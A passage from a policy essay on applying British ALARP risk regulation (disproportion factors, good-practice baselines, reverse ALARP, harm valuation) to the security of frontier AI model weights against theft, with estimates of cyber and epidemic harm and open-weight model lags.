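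If the risk were broadly acceptable, the developer would have to follow good practice and could usually stop there. But the legal duty still applies below 1 in a million, so the duty holder must provide a better standard if one is reasonably practicable. Inspectors will rarely spend time looking for one, though.

Developers could adopt a scale like this voluntarily. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses the ALARP regions as one way for AI companies to use more than one threshold, so that some risks are unacceptable in all circumstances and others are acceptable only with specific safety measures. The paper also suggests using thresholds to inform major decisions without determining them. Using thresholds this way is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it gives up the firm upper limit that makes the unacceptable region useful. HSE has said since the 1990s that the people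 who bear a risk, not experts alone, should make the final judgement about whether it is tolerable, and a developer that set its own limits would be making that judgement for them.

### Recommendation 6

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wants to change what happens in the broadly acceptable region. At present, ONR requires nuclear operators in that region to reduce risk further if they reasonably can. The Taskforce complains that operators and inspectors therefore treat very low levels as targets. For people living near a nuclear site, ONR converted the risk of 1 in a million into a radiation dose of 0.02 millisieverts a year. According to the UK government, the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, or 130 times as much.

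Recommendation 6 asks the government, rather than the regulators, to define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry. Ministers would then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The Taskforce considered a fixed dose below which an operator would never face further demands, but preferred this presumption.

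In March 2026 the government promised that a panel of experts would report on the question by June. It asked the panel to consider whether such a direction would be appropriate, but did not promise to issue one. It also ruled out any change to HSE's general framework or to the numerical boundaries that other industries use. The government's definition was still overdue when Wangmo wrote in late September, and it is unclear whether the panel has reported since. ONR is meant to use the panel's findings in its revised safety principles. It consulted on those from July to September, and nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

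A similar rule for model weights could be very generous to developers. In the example of the attack that kills 100,000 people, the risk to each individual is 1 in 35 million. If "broadly acceptable" were defined only by individual risk, this risk would automatically count as ALARP, and the developer would not have to do more unless the regulator found compelling reasons. A law on weights that copied Recommendation 6 would therefore need a definition that takes mass deaths into account.

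### What the factor is for

HSE's factors are hard to defend because it is unclear what they correct for. They may be meant to correct for uncertainty, but HSE's sensitivity rule already deals with wrong inputs, so the factors would count uncertainty twice. A correction for uncertainty should also grow as the estimates get worse, whereas HSE's factor grows with the size of the risk. A risk that nobody can measure therefore gets a smaller factor than a high, well-measured risk if the best guess is low. This could easily happen with the theft of weights.

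Aversion to disasters is a better fit. HSE gives more weight to hazards that could kill many people at once. But in its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, HSE reported that research had questioned giving large accidents an explicit mathematical weighting, and it told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead. On that measure, a 1% chance of killing 100 people counts the same as one certain death. If an analyst did put a higher value on each death in a disaster, also applying a disproportion factor of 10 would count the aversion twice.

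The factor might instead correct for the duty holder's self-interest. The benefit side of the formula already includes harm to other people in full, so the factor isn't needed to make a developer consider that harm. It can offset estimates that favour the company, but only up to a point, since a company that knows the factor can exaggerate its costs to match. HSE addresses this directly by having inspectors challenge costs that look excessive and exclude any "gold plating".

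A more convincing justification is that the people at risk have not agreed to it. HSE observed in 1992 that people want the risks others impose on them to be very low compared with the risks they choose for themselves. Its upper limit on risk is accordingly ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Most of the people whom a stolen model could harm would have no say in how the developer guarded it, and many would never have used it. It seems fair that the developer should pay more than the value of the harm to protect them, but a regulator can't work out from fairness alone whether to multiply that value by 2 or by 10.

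The numbers are largely arbitrary. HSE conceded in the withdrawn guidance that a maximum of 10 "has been suggested" and that the way the factor rises with risk is "still unclear". But a factor of 1 is also a choice, and it ignores the word "gross". HSE also suggests looking at what duty holders did in comparable circumstances, which gives an inspector a firmer basis for judgment than a number alone. AI developers have very few such comparisons to draw on, whereas chemical plant operators have decades of them.

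*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* offers a different kind of defence, citing Aven, a writer on risk, for the point that ALARP may ensure continuous efforts to reduce risk. A duty holder can't stop for good after passing a fixed mark, because a control that was too expensive last year may be cheap enough now. This supports a test that developers must keep applying, but the argument would hold for almost any disproportion factor.

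For model weights, the choice of factor will often make no difference. If the £4 million control might avert only £10,000 of harm, the developer could refuse it under a factor of either 2 or 10. If it might avert £100 million, the developer would have to adopt it under either factor.

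## Good practice as the baseline before any weighing

Most duty holders never need a disproportion factor, because they comply with the law by taking the precautions established for their kind of hazard. HSE tells its new staff that they can decide the great majority of cases by referring to existing good practice. A duty holder weighs cost against benefit only for measures that go beyond good practice, or where no established practice fits. Starting with good practice would suit model weights, because a developer can follow an established practice without knowing the probability of theft.

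### The order of reasoning

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), a guide for inspectors, gives five steps for hazards that could harm many people at once and that good practice does not fully cover. The duty holder should:

1. review how accidents could happen and how it would prevent or limit them
2. identify the relevant good practice
3. comply with it as far as it applies
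4. ask whether other measures would reduce the risk further
5. adopt those that are reasonably practicable.

The gross disproportion test applies only at the fifth step, and for simpler hazards the duty holder can often stop after the third. Whoever established a good practice should already have considered its cost, its feasibility and the risk that remains, so HSE does not make each duty holder repeat that work. The duty holder still has to show that the practice is relevant and up to date.

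A duty holder must meet the baseline even if it estimates that the risk is low. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites quotes the principle that controls must implement authoritative good practice "irrespective of situation based risk estimates". If an accident could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. Under the same approach, an AI developer could not avoid basic security by arguing that an attack is unlikely.

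The duty holder also can't use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against good practice. HSE allows one exception, for an alternative that the duty holder has shown "unequivocally" to be at least as effective. Suppose that good practice for weights included a physical security key for every employee who can reach them, that the keys cost £300,000 a year, and that the developer estimated they would avert £10,000 of harm a year. The cost is 30 times the benefit, which exceeds any disproportion factor in use. The developer would still have to issue the keys or find another login method that is just as hard to defeat. Proving that two security methods are equally good is difficult, because a developer can't test them against a foreign intelligence agency the way a manufacturer can run two pumps until they fail.

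The rule is less strict for existing installations. HSE expects new installations to start from current good practice, but owners of existing ones need only adopt it so far as is reasonably practicable, and may arrive at a partial solution. A developer planning a data centre could therefore face a stricter baseline than a competitor already running one.

All of this is regulators' policy rather than statute. The October 2025 edition of *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, says that relevant good practice has no legal basis and that duty holders may meet the law in another way. ONR expects its view of good practice to be persuasive in court, but a judge could disagree. HSE (2025) is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines, most of which are more than 20 years old, but does not intend to change the principles of its three regions of risk.

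### Removing a control: "reverse ALARP"

Safety engineers use "reverse ALARP" to mean a cost-benefit argument for removing an existing control. The duty holder argues that the control can be removed because it costs far more than it is worth and the law would not require it today.

Regulators rarely allow a control to be relaxed. HSE says this will be exceptional and gives two examples of what might justify it: new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or a large fall in the number of people at risk. In both examples the justification is a smaller hazard, not a wish to save money.

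Part of this reluctance follows from the arithmetic. Take a control that costs £20 million to install, lasts ten years, costs £500,000 a year to run and averts £200,000 of expected harm a year. Without discounting, the figures are:

- Before installation, the control costs £2.5 million a year, or 12.5 times its benefit. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse it.
- After installation, the developer has already spent the £20 million. Removing the control would save only £500,000 a year, or 2.5 times the benefit, so the same factor requires the developer to keep it.

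The arithmetic gives less protection to a control whose main cost is staff time, such as a second person's approval, because removing the control saves nearly all of its cost. Only the regulator's policy therefore keeps it in place.

HSE's two exceptions have fairly clear equivalents for weights. Testing might show that a model gives criminals much less help than its developer feared, or another company might publish a better model for anyone to download. Either would reduce the harm a theft could do, so the developer could reasonably ask to relax its controls.

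However, a strict ban on reverse ALARP can discourage developers from trying new controls. A developer that is unsure whether its researchers can work behind an air gap may never try one if it expects to have to keep it. A regulator could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to a trial with a fixed end date.

### What counts as good, relevant and established

HSE defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that it has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law when a duty holder applies them properly to a relevant case. A control is therefore not automatically good practice because most companies use it.

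ONR explains each word in the term "relevant good practice". A practice can be a physical barrier, a training scheme, a maintenance schedule or a method of analysing risk. "Good" means good enough to reduce the risk to ALARP. ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider best practice, because the law does not require it. Whether a practice is relevant depends on who produced it, which legal duty it serves and how closely the circumstances match.

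ONR also ranks the sources by the weight they would probably carry in court:

1. Approved codes of practice, which have a special status in law.
2. Guidance published by the regulator.
3. Other written sources, such as national and international standards and guidance from industry bodies.
4. Unwritten practices that are well established in an industry.

HSE explains that if a prosecutor proves a company did not follow the relevant part of an approved code, the court will find the company at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way. A company that did follow the code has done enough to comply on the matters the code covers. No British regulator has approved such a code for model weights, so a developer would have to look further down the list.

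HSE recognises a practice as good practice only if it takes account of its costs and benefits, defines when it applies, and exists in writing or as an established custom. The practice should also rely as far as possible on removing hazards and on physical engineering, and as little as possible on people following procedures. For model weights, removing a hazard would mean deleting copies that nobody uses. An air gap is closer to physical engineering, while a two-person rule is mostly procedure. A regulator following this ranking would prefer the air gap if both protected the weights equally well, although it disrupts more work.

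Regulators already apply the concept of relevant good practice to security as well as safety. ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) describes it as methods that an industry widely accepts as effective for "safety, security, or safeguards outcomes". A law on the theft of model weights could use the concept without broadening it.

### Why the baseline rises

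HSE says good practice can properly change when technology improves, controls become cheaper, people learn more about a hazard, or society becomes less willing to live with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complains that instead the newest plant sets the standard for the next one. Designers copy what the regulator last accepted because they expect this to be the easiest way to get approval, and some lack the expertise to argue for anything else. The standard then rises with no clear link to an increase in risk. Some in the industry even mistakenly call good practice "regulatory good practice".

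The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor shows how this can go wrong. Its spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, which is standard for boiling water reactors, and the developer cited experience abroad to argue that the risk was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors objected that good practice was the 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. Meeting that limit would have required two lifting systems, the 230-metre ramp or major changes to the building. According to the Taskforce, some of these alternatives would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after a long, expensive dispute.

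The inspectors misjudged relevance. A limit can be good practice at Sizewell B but irrelevant to a reactor that handles its fuel differently. ONR's own guide covers this, so the case is evidence that the inspectors misapplied the concept, not that the concept is wrong.

ONR's targets for radiation doses are a better example of the ratchet. HSE's nuclear inspectors, ONR's predecessors, lowered them in 2006 to reflect falling average doses in the industry. ONR notes that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Companies that had reduced doses more than required therefore helped to set a stricter target for everyone.

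AI developers could face the same incentive. If a laboratory expected that building the first air-gapped cluster would lead the regulator to make air gaps compulsory, it might not build one, or might keep it secret. It might instead welcome a rule that its smaller competitors would struggle to afford. ONR holds all duty holders to the same standard whatever their size and resources, so under its approach a small laboratory could not use lack of money as a reason not to comply.

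Still, a rising baseline is easier to justify for theft than for radiation. Attackers acquire better tools, so a precaution that stopped criminals in 2024 may not stop them now, whereas a given dose of radiation does the same damage every year. The Taskforce also left nuclear security out of its review, so its examples of wastefulness all come from safety and the environment.

### Recommendation 7 and the 2026 policy

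In Recommendation 7, the Taskforce asks ONR and the Environment Agency to revise their guidance to make clear that it is for inspectors, make it more consistent, and focus it on safety principles rather than particular ways of meeting them. It also asks the regulators to expect duty holders to identify the relevant good practice themselves, including practice from other high-hazard sectors. The Taskforce names aviation, oil and gas, and pharmaceuticals as industries that control serious hazards and still bring new products to market quickly. A regulator could challenge a duty holder's choice, but in proportion to the risk.

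*Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. By then ONR had set up a policy team to run workshops for inspectors and companies that had misunderstood good practice. On 30 September it announced a policy called "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement". In its notice, which nuclear-news reposted below Wangmo's article, ONR describes good practice as a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. Inspectors may draw on approved codes, published guidance, and wider industry and international sources, including those from outside the nuclear sector. ONR says the policy does not lower standards of safety or security.

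The September notice does not settle whether ONR has given up the power to decide what counts as good practice. In its October 2025 guide, ONR wrote that regulators determine good practice for their own decisions and that the courts make the final decision. Under Recommendation 7, the duty holder would identify it first. The notice is about how inspectors use good practice, which suggests ONR has kept much of its earlier role.

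The order could matter a great deal for model weights, because a developer that picks the comparison can choose an industry with lax security. The regulator then has to show why another industry is more relevant, and a regulator with few AI specialists might lose that argument.

### What developers do, promise and recommend

A British regulator looking for good practice in securing model weights would start with the largest developers' own policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each ties stronger security to more dangerous capabilities.

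The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

Developers revise their policies often, so the table gives the date of the version or rule that each row describes. A regulator would have to check for later changes.

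| Source and date | Security for weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection against most non-state attackers for its most capable models; leaves out state programmes that target the company and the most sophisticated insiders | Done, by the company's own account |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company's own "High" security standard for models with "High" dangerous capabilities; no RAND level | Promised; OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had activated its "High" safeguards for one product |
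| Google DeepMind, 2025 | About SL2 for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks; SL3 or SL4 for models that greatly speed up or automate AI research | Recommended levels in the company's own framework |
| EU AI Act, from August 2025 | An "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Legal duty |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | A security goal that covers outside non-state attackers and insiders, with a list of measures | Promised by the companies that signed |
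| California, from January 2026 | A published account of how the developer secures unreleased weights | Legal duty to publish and comply; no set level |
| RAND, 2024 | Benchmarks for SL1 to SL5 | Recommended only |

A regulator should be cautious in judging which controls companies already have in place. When Anthropic announced its stronger protections in May 2025, it listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. That list is much more specific than a promise, but outsiders cannot easily check it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. A regulator should not count those recommendations as established practice merely because they appear in a company's policy.

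The EU Code comes closest to a British approved code. Until a formal European standard exists, companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and those that don't follow it must show another adequate way of complying. Its listed controls include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every place that holds them, restricting and logging access, screening staff and paying outsiders to attempt a break-in. In Britain it would be only one of ONR's "other written sources", but it is detailed, and several leading developers have signed it.

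California's law is less useful as a baseline. It requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

### The baseline for weights in late 2026

On this evidence, a regulator could already treat SL2 as established practice. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL2 involves, and most of it is ordinary security that any large technology company should have. SL3 is a reasonable baseline for a model whose own developer considers it dangerous. Anthropic's standard and the EU Code's goal both cover roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop, although Anthropic's leaves out some insiders. A developer could object that the sources do not agree closely enough on the controls, and at SL3 that objection might well succeed for particular controls.

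SL4 and SL5 go beyond the baseline. Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL4 for some future models, but one company's recommendation is not enough to establish a practice.

The SL5 Standard could not yet count as good practice. It is a preliminary draft, no regulator has recognised it, and the leading developers' practice falls short of it. It also fails HSE's requirement that good practice take account of costs and benefits, because it has no guidance on when SL5 is worth the money. The draft belongs in the fourth of HSE's five steps, where the duty holder looks for further measures. A developer that ignored it would find it hard to claim that it had looked properly.

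This could change quickly. If two or three leading developers built to the standard and a public standards body adopted it, a regulator could recognise it without a new law. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to avoid going first on the most expensive controls.

### Are the rules for classified facilities relevant?

For decades, governments have used guarded rooms, isolated networks and vetted staff to protect secrets from foreign intelligence agencies. DESNZ's *Ways of Working* (2025), the energy department's guide to ALARP for the nuclear industry, says that practice others have already applied and accepted can be enough without new studies, provided it is "genuinely relevant to the specific circumstances".

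The best argument for borrowing these rules is that a foreign agency trying to steal a model's weights will use the same methods it uses against a defence ministry. A developer therefore has little reason to invent its own defences.

Classified sites and AI developers differ in most other circumstances. Staff at a classified site mainly read documents or run a limited set of programs, while AI researchers change and test their models all day on thousands of chips. A government can investigate applicants in ways that a private employer cannot, and can refuse clearance to foreigners, who make up a large share of AI researchers. Taxpayers pay for the delays that security causes at a classified site. Governments wrote these rules to protect national security, and an AI developer has no reason to assume that anyone weighed their costs as HSE requires. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce notes a similar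 difficulty within the nuclear industry, where civil standards may not be good practice for defence sites.

Some of the rules are therefore more relevant than others. Specifications for a room that resists eavesdropping should work for a server hall that holds weights, because walls and radio signals behave the same way in both. Rules on who may enter need more adaptation, and a ban on foreign staff might exclude much of a laboratory's research team. ONR discourages mixing parts of different standards where one complete standard exists, but there is no complete standard for weights, so some mixing is unavoidable. A regulator that imposed the whole classified rulebook on a private laboratory would risk repeating the inspectors' mistake over the Sizewell B lifting limit.

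### Could the developers write their own baseline?

The main objection to using good practice here is that only a few firms build the most capable models, and they compete with each other. If three or four AI developers all spend little on security, none stands out. They also employ many of the people who understand the subject, so the consensus that HSE looks for would largely be theirs. Google DeepMind has argued, correctly, that strict security at one developer achieves much less if the others do not match it, which also gives every developer a reason to wait for the others.

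Under HSE's definition, a practice is good only if the regulator recognises it as satisfying the law, so firms cannot make a weak practice good by all adopting it. This only partly solves the problem, because the regulator also needs a better practice to point to. The usual reply is that it can borrow one from other sectors.

Borrowing a baseline from other industries works well for ordinary intrusion. Banks, cloud providers and defence contractors all face stolen passwords, unpatched software and dishonest employees, and public standards such as the American NIST catalogue cover these problems in detail. An AI developer can't plausibly claim that its staff passwords need less protection than a bank's. Since attackers usually try the easiest route first, a borrowed baseline would also cover many of the most likely thefts.

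Borrowing good practice from other industries works less well where weights differ from what those industries protect. A bank can keep its most important cryptographic keys inside a tamper-resistant box and never let them out, but a developer has to load its weights onto large numbers of chips to use them. No other industry has an established defence against someone reconstructing a model from its answers. On these points the developers' own practice may be all that exists, and the objection stands. The regulator should then treat good practice as missing, which is one of the cases where HSE recommends a cost-benefit analysis.

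Of the three test cases, restricted access in some form is already part of the baseline, since the EU Code lists it and any competent security team would insist on it. Anthropic's account and long use in other fields, including the custody of nuclear weapons, support including two-person approval, but a regulator would have to argue that it is established among AI developers. An air gap around a whole development network goes well beyond what the developers' policies promise. To refuse one, a developer would have to show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm averted, which requires a figure for that harm.

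## Putting a money value on the harm a theft would cause

A developer that wants to refuse an air gap has to compare its cost with the money value of the harm the air gap would prevent, which depends on what a thief would do with the weights. The copying itself injures nobody, but people are harmed later if the thief, or someone else who obtains the weights, uses the model in an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

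### The harm formula

For one year, the calculation is:

harm averted = fall in the probability of theft × probability that the thief misuses or spreads the model × extra harm that follows, in money.

The earlier example of a theft that does £10 billion of harm combined the last two terms. The average would be the same if one thief in four misused or spread the model and each such theft caused £40 billion of extra harm.

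The middle term depends on the thief. A hobbyist might post the weights online the same day, while an intelligence agency would probably keep them to itself. An analyst should therefore do the calculation separately for each class of attacker and add up the results. Otherwise, the analysis would credit a control that stops only spies with preventing harm that criminals would cause.

Under HSE's rules, the benefits of a measure include every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community, counting deaths, injuries, ill health and, where relevant, environmental damage. The duty holder can also count the emergency response avoided, such as evacuations, decontamination, food bans and restrictions on land. If a measure aimed at one kind of accident also reduces another risk, both benefits count. A two-person rule that stops an employee from stealing a model might also stop one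 from tampering with it, and the developer should include that benefit.

### The value of preventing a fatality

British regulators compare deaths with costs using a figure called the value of preventing a fatality. It is based largely on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying, and does not put a price on any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay £27 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2.7 million to prevent one death on average.

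The £1,336,800 per death in HSE's chemical plant example dates from 2003 and covers human suffering, lost output and medical costs. HSE doubles it for deaths from cancer. HSE also says the value should rise in line with national income per head, which in Britain has roughly doubled in cash terms since 2003. That suggests about £2.7 million today. An assessment for a regulator should use the official figure from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which has averages for 2024/25. HSE considers even those very uncertain and recommends checking whether a different value would change the result.

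American figures for the value of preventing a death are much higher. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses $8.75 million, adjusted for inflation from about $7 million in US government guidance for 2020. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. At $1.30 to the pound, $8.75 million is about two and a half times the British estimate and $13.7 million is about four times. A developer with offices in London and San Francisco could therefore value the harm from the same theft quite differently depending on which country's figure it used, though this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many people would die.

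### The developer's own loss

A developer whose model is stolen could lose sales and its lead over competitors, and have to pay for an investigation. The nearest thing to a published estimate of this harm is the cost of training the model, but that is a poor measure because the developer still has the model after the theft. The developer loses exclusive use of the model, which might be worth far more than the training cost in the first month and almost nothing two years later.

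HSE doesn't treat the duty holder's own avoided losses as a safety benefit. It subtracts them from the cost of the measure. This sounds like bookkeeping, but the disproportion factor multiplies only the benefits. Take a control that costs £12 million a year, saves the developer £5 million a year in expected losses and averts £1 million of harm to other people:

- Under HSE's rule, the net cost is £7 million and the benefit is £1 million, a ratio of 7.
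- If the developer's losses counted as a benefit, the cost would be £12 million and the benefit £6 million, a ratio of 2.

With a factor of 5, the developer could refuse the control under HSE's rule but would have to adopt it under the alternative. HSE's approach makes sense, since there is no reason to legally require a company to spend several pounds to save itself one pound. HSE also does not require duty holders to consider damage to their reputation, share price or market share, which are probably the losses that worry an AI developer most.

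### Cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to quantify AI-assisted hacking comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four quantities to give an expected yearly loss in dollars:

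number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The team first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. It then asked how the numbers would change if the attackers had an AI system that could solve particular hacking tasks from two benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other kinds of attack, the team had a language model play five experts. The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models.

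Turning this into a benefit for the harm formula is difficult. Murray and colleagues report their main results as ratios to the baseline without AI, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They could compare human and simulated experts in only one model, where the humans' estimates of the increase were in places more than ten times as large. In two models, attackers did less damage with AI than without it. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to their ranges, which were too narrow to include the worst outcomes.

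The baseline is also wrong for a theft. Criminals already use AI, so a stolen model adds only what it can do beyond the AI they have now. The risk models do fit a theft well in one respect, because they assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, as a thief would.

A rough way to value the harm is to start from total losses to cybercrime. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total were £200 billion, a stolen model that increased it by 1% would do £2 billion of harm a year. A regulator should treat the 1% as a guess.

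Under a law with the scope of the 1974 Act, most of that £2 billion would not count, because the Act does not cover stolen money. Deaths and injuries would count, such as those from ransomware that shut down a hospital's emergency department or an attack that contaminated a water supply. An analyst would need to estimate those separately, and a dollar total for cybercrime would not help.

### Biological misuse

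Righetti, writing for the research organisation GovAI, gives the fullest calculation of how AI might add to deaths from epidemics. The calculation covers one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti estimates in turn how many people have the resources, how many of them could make a virus, how many would escape detection, how many would try, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

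Righetti then supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers to plan. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Each death counts as $8.75 million, plus $0.57 million for damage to the economy:

12,000 extra deaths × $9.32 million = about $112 billion a year.

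The report rounds this to $100 billion. At the British value of £2.7 million, the deaths alone come to about £32 billion.

Righetti bases the economic damage on studies of how past and hypothetical pandemics reduce output. An average epidemic in the model kills 2.5 million people and costs $1.43 trillion, or 1.3% of world output. Including the deaths, the total is about $23 trillion. (Righetti's report also gives $9 trillion, which does not match its inputs.) In one World Bank estimate that Righetti cites, two thirds of the economic loss from a pandemic like that of 1918 comes from people's efforts to avoid infection. HSE counts avoided evacuations as a benefit, so it would presumably count avoided lockdowns too.

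The weakest input is the number of people who would try. No one has carried out an attack of this kind, so Righetti uses comparisons, such as the rate at which Americans try to assassinate presidents. He thinks further research is unlikely to narrow the range much. The 90% range for yearly deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave a middle estimate of 8,000, with a similarly wide range.

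Another problem with using the 14,000 in the harm formula is that it appears to be a median, whereas expected harm is an average. Rare epidemics with tens of millions of deaths raise the average without moving the median. Multiplying Righetti's central estimates for the probability and size of an epidemic gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice as many. The 14,000 also leaves out harm to survivors. At HSE's 2003 values, seven permanently incapacitating illnesses count for about as much as one death, so an epidemic that permanently disabled seven people for each one it killed would do about twice the harm of the deaths alone.

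The other main source is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This suggests that the higher forecast applied from the start and that these experts were poor judges of AI progress.

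In the survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if developers had to keep their best models' weights private and guard those models against jailbreaking, and companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders. A theft would undo the developer's measures but leave the screening in place, so the difference of 0.85 percentage points is an upper limit on the risk a theft would add in that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives no separate figure for the effect of private weights.

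The two sources broadly agree, but they are not independent, because Righetti also co-wrote the institute's study. Both are about a world where huge numbers of people have access to the capability, not about theft. A theft would create that world only if the thief let the weights spread. An agency that stole the weights and kept them to itself would add very few potential lone attackers.

### A rival state's gain

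When a government agency steals a model, the harm comes from what its government does with it. That government might find weaknesses in another country's networks, speed up weapons research or build its own next model sooner. No one seems to have published an estimate of this harm in money, and it is hard to see what a good estimate would be based on.

If analysts value the harm at the cost of training the model, they are measuring what the thief saves, and one country's saving does not necessarily harm another. If a rival's hospitals used the stolen model to diagnose patients, the developer would lose some sales and many people would be better off. The harm comes only from hostile uses, which depend on relations between governments, and these can change completely within the lifetime of a data centre.

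The harm from a theft is more practical to measure in time than in money. A theft saves a rival the time it would have needed to build or obtain an equal model, and that time may be short.

### What a theft adds when open models are close behind

Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. If one is already as capable as the stolen model, the thief gains nothing they couldn't already get for free. If one will be as capable in a few months, the theft matters mainly during those months.

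*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general capability index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model.

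The delay is longer for hacking. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a similar range of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The formula uses the lag in years. Suppose a stolen model would cause £12 billion of extra harm a year until an open model matched it. The theft would cause £3 billion of extra harm if the lag were three months, £6.5 billion if it were six and a half months, and £60 billion if it were five years. A theft late in the model's life causes less extra harm because less time remains before an open model catches up.

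This assumes that attackers keep attacking at a steady rate, so that each extra month brings extra victims. Some harms would instead happen once, a little earlier than otherwise. HSE discounts future health and safety benefits at 1.5% a year, so it would value delaying a £10 billion disaster by three months at only about £37 million. That is too low if people use the three months well. For example, a software company can prevent the attack by repairing the flaw that the model would have found.

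Open models that are good at hacking reduce criminals' need for stolen weights but do not remove it. According to Epoch AI, the open model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have made it pointless to restrict access to AI that is good at hacking. This overstates the case. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models, and half a year with a clearly better tool is worth a lot to a criminal gang.

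The measured lag may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, but an attacker cares about performance on problems that nobody published in advance.

### Where the open-model argument fails

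All of these measurements compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models match it three months after release, a thief who takes it on the first day of internal use gets a nine-month lead. The lag between public models is least informative for companies that use their best models mainly for internal research, the kind of company the SL5 Standard is meant for.

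A thief who steals a model that can do AI research can use it to build a better one. Suppose the stolen model doubles the pace of the thief's research for the six months it takes an open model to catch up with it. By then, the thief has done an extra six months of work and is still ahead. This requires a great deal of computing power, which rules out most criminals but not states. For a thief with enough computing power, multiplying the yearly harm by the time an open model takes to catch up underestimates the harm.

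A thief can strip out a model's safeguards, so a theft can add harm even if the public can already use the model. That added harm should be measured against what people can already do with the best available model that has no effective safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that evaluators set it, so a model without effective safeguards is already free to download, a few months behind the best models.

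When several developers hold similar models, each can argue that a thief who failed to steal its weights would steal a competitor's instead, so its own security averts little extra harm. If a regulator accepted this argument from all of them, none would have to protect its weights, although together they could prevent most of the harm. A law on weights should therefore let a developer lower its estimate of the harm because similar models are already public, or very soon will be, but not because other companies have poor security.

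### A worked example

The example below assumes a control that reduces the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. That reduction is invented and is the same in all three cases, so only the estimate of harm varies. The epidemic death toll is worldwide, and each death is valued at £2.7 million.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
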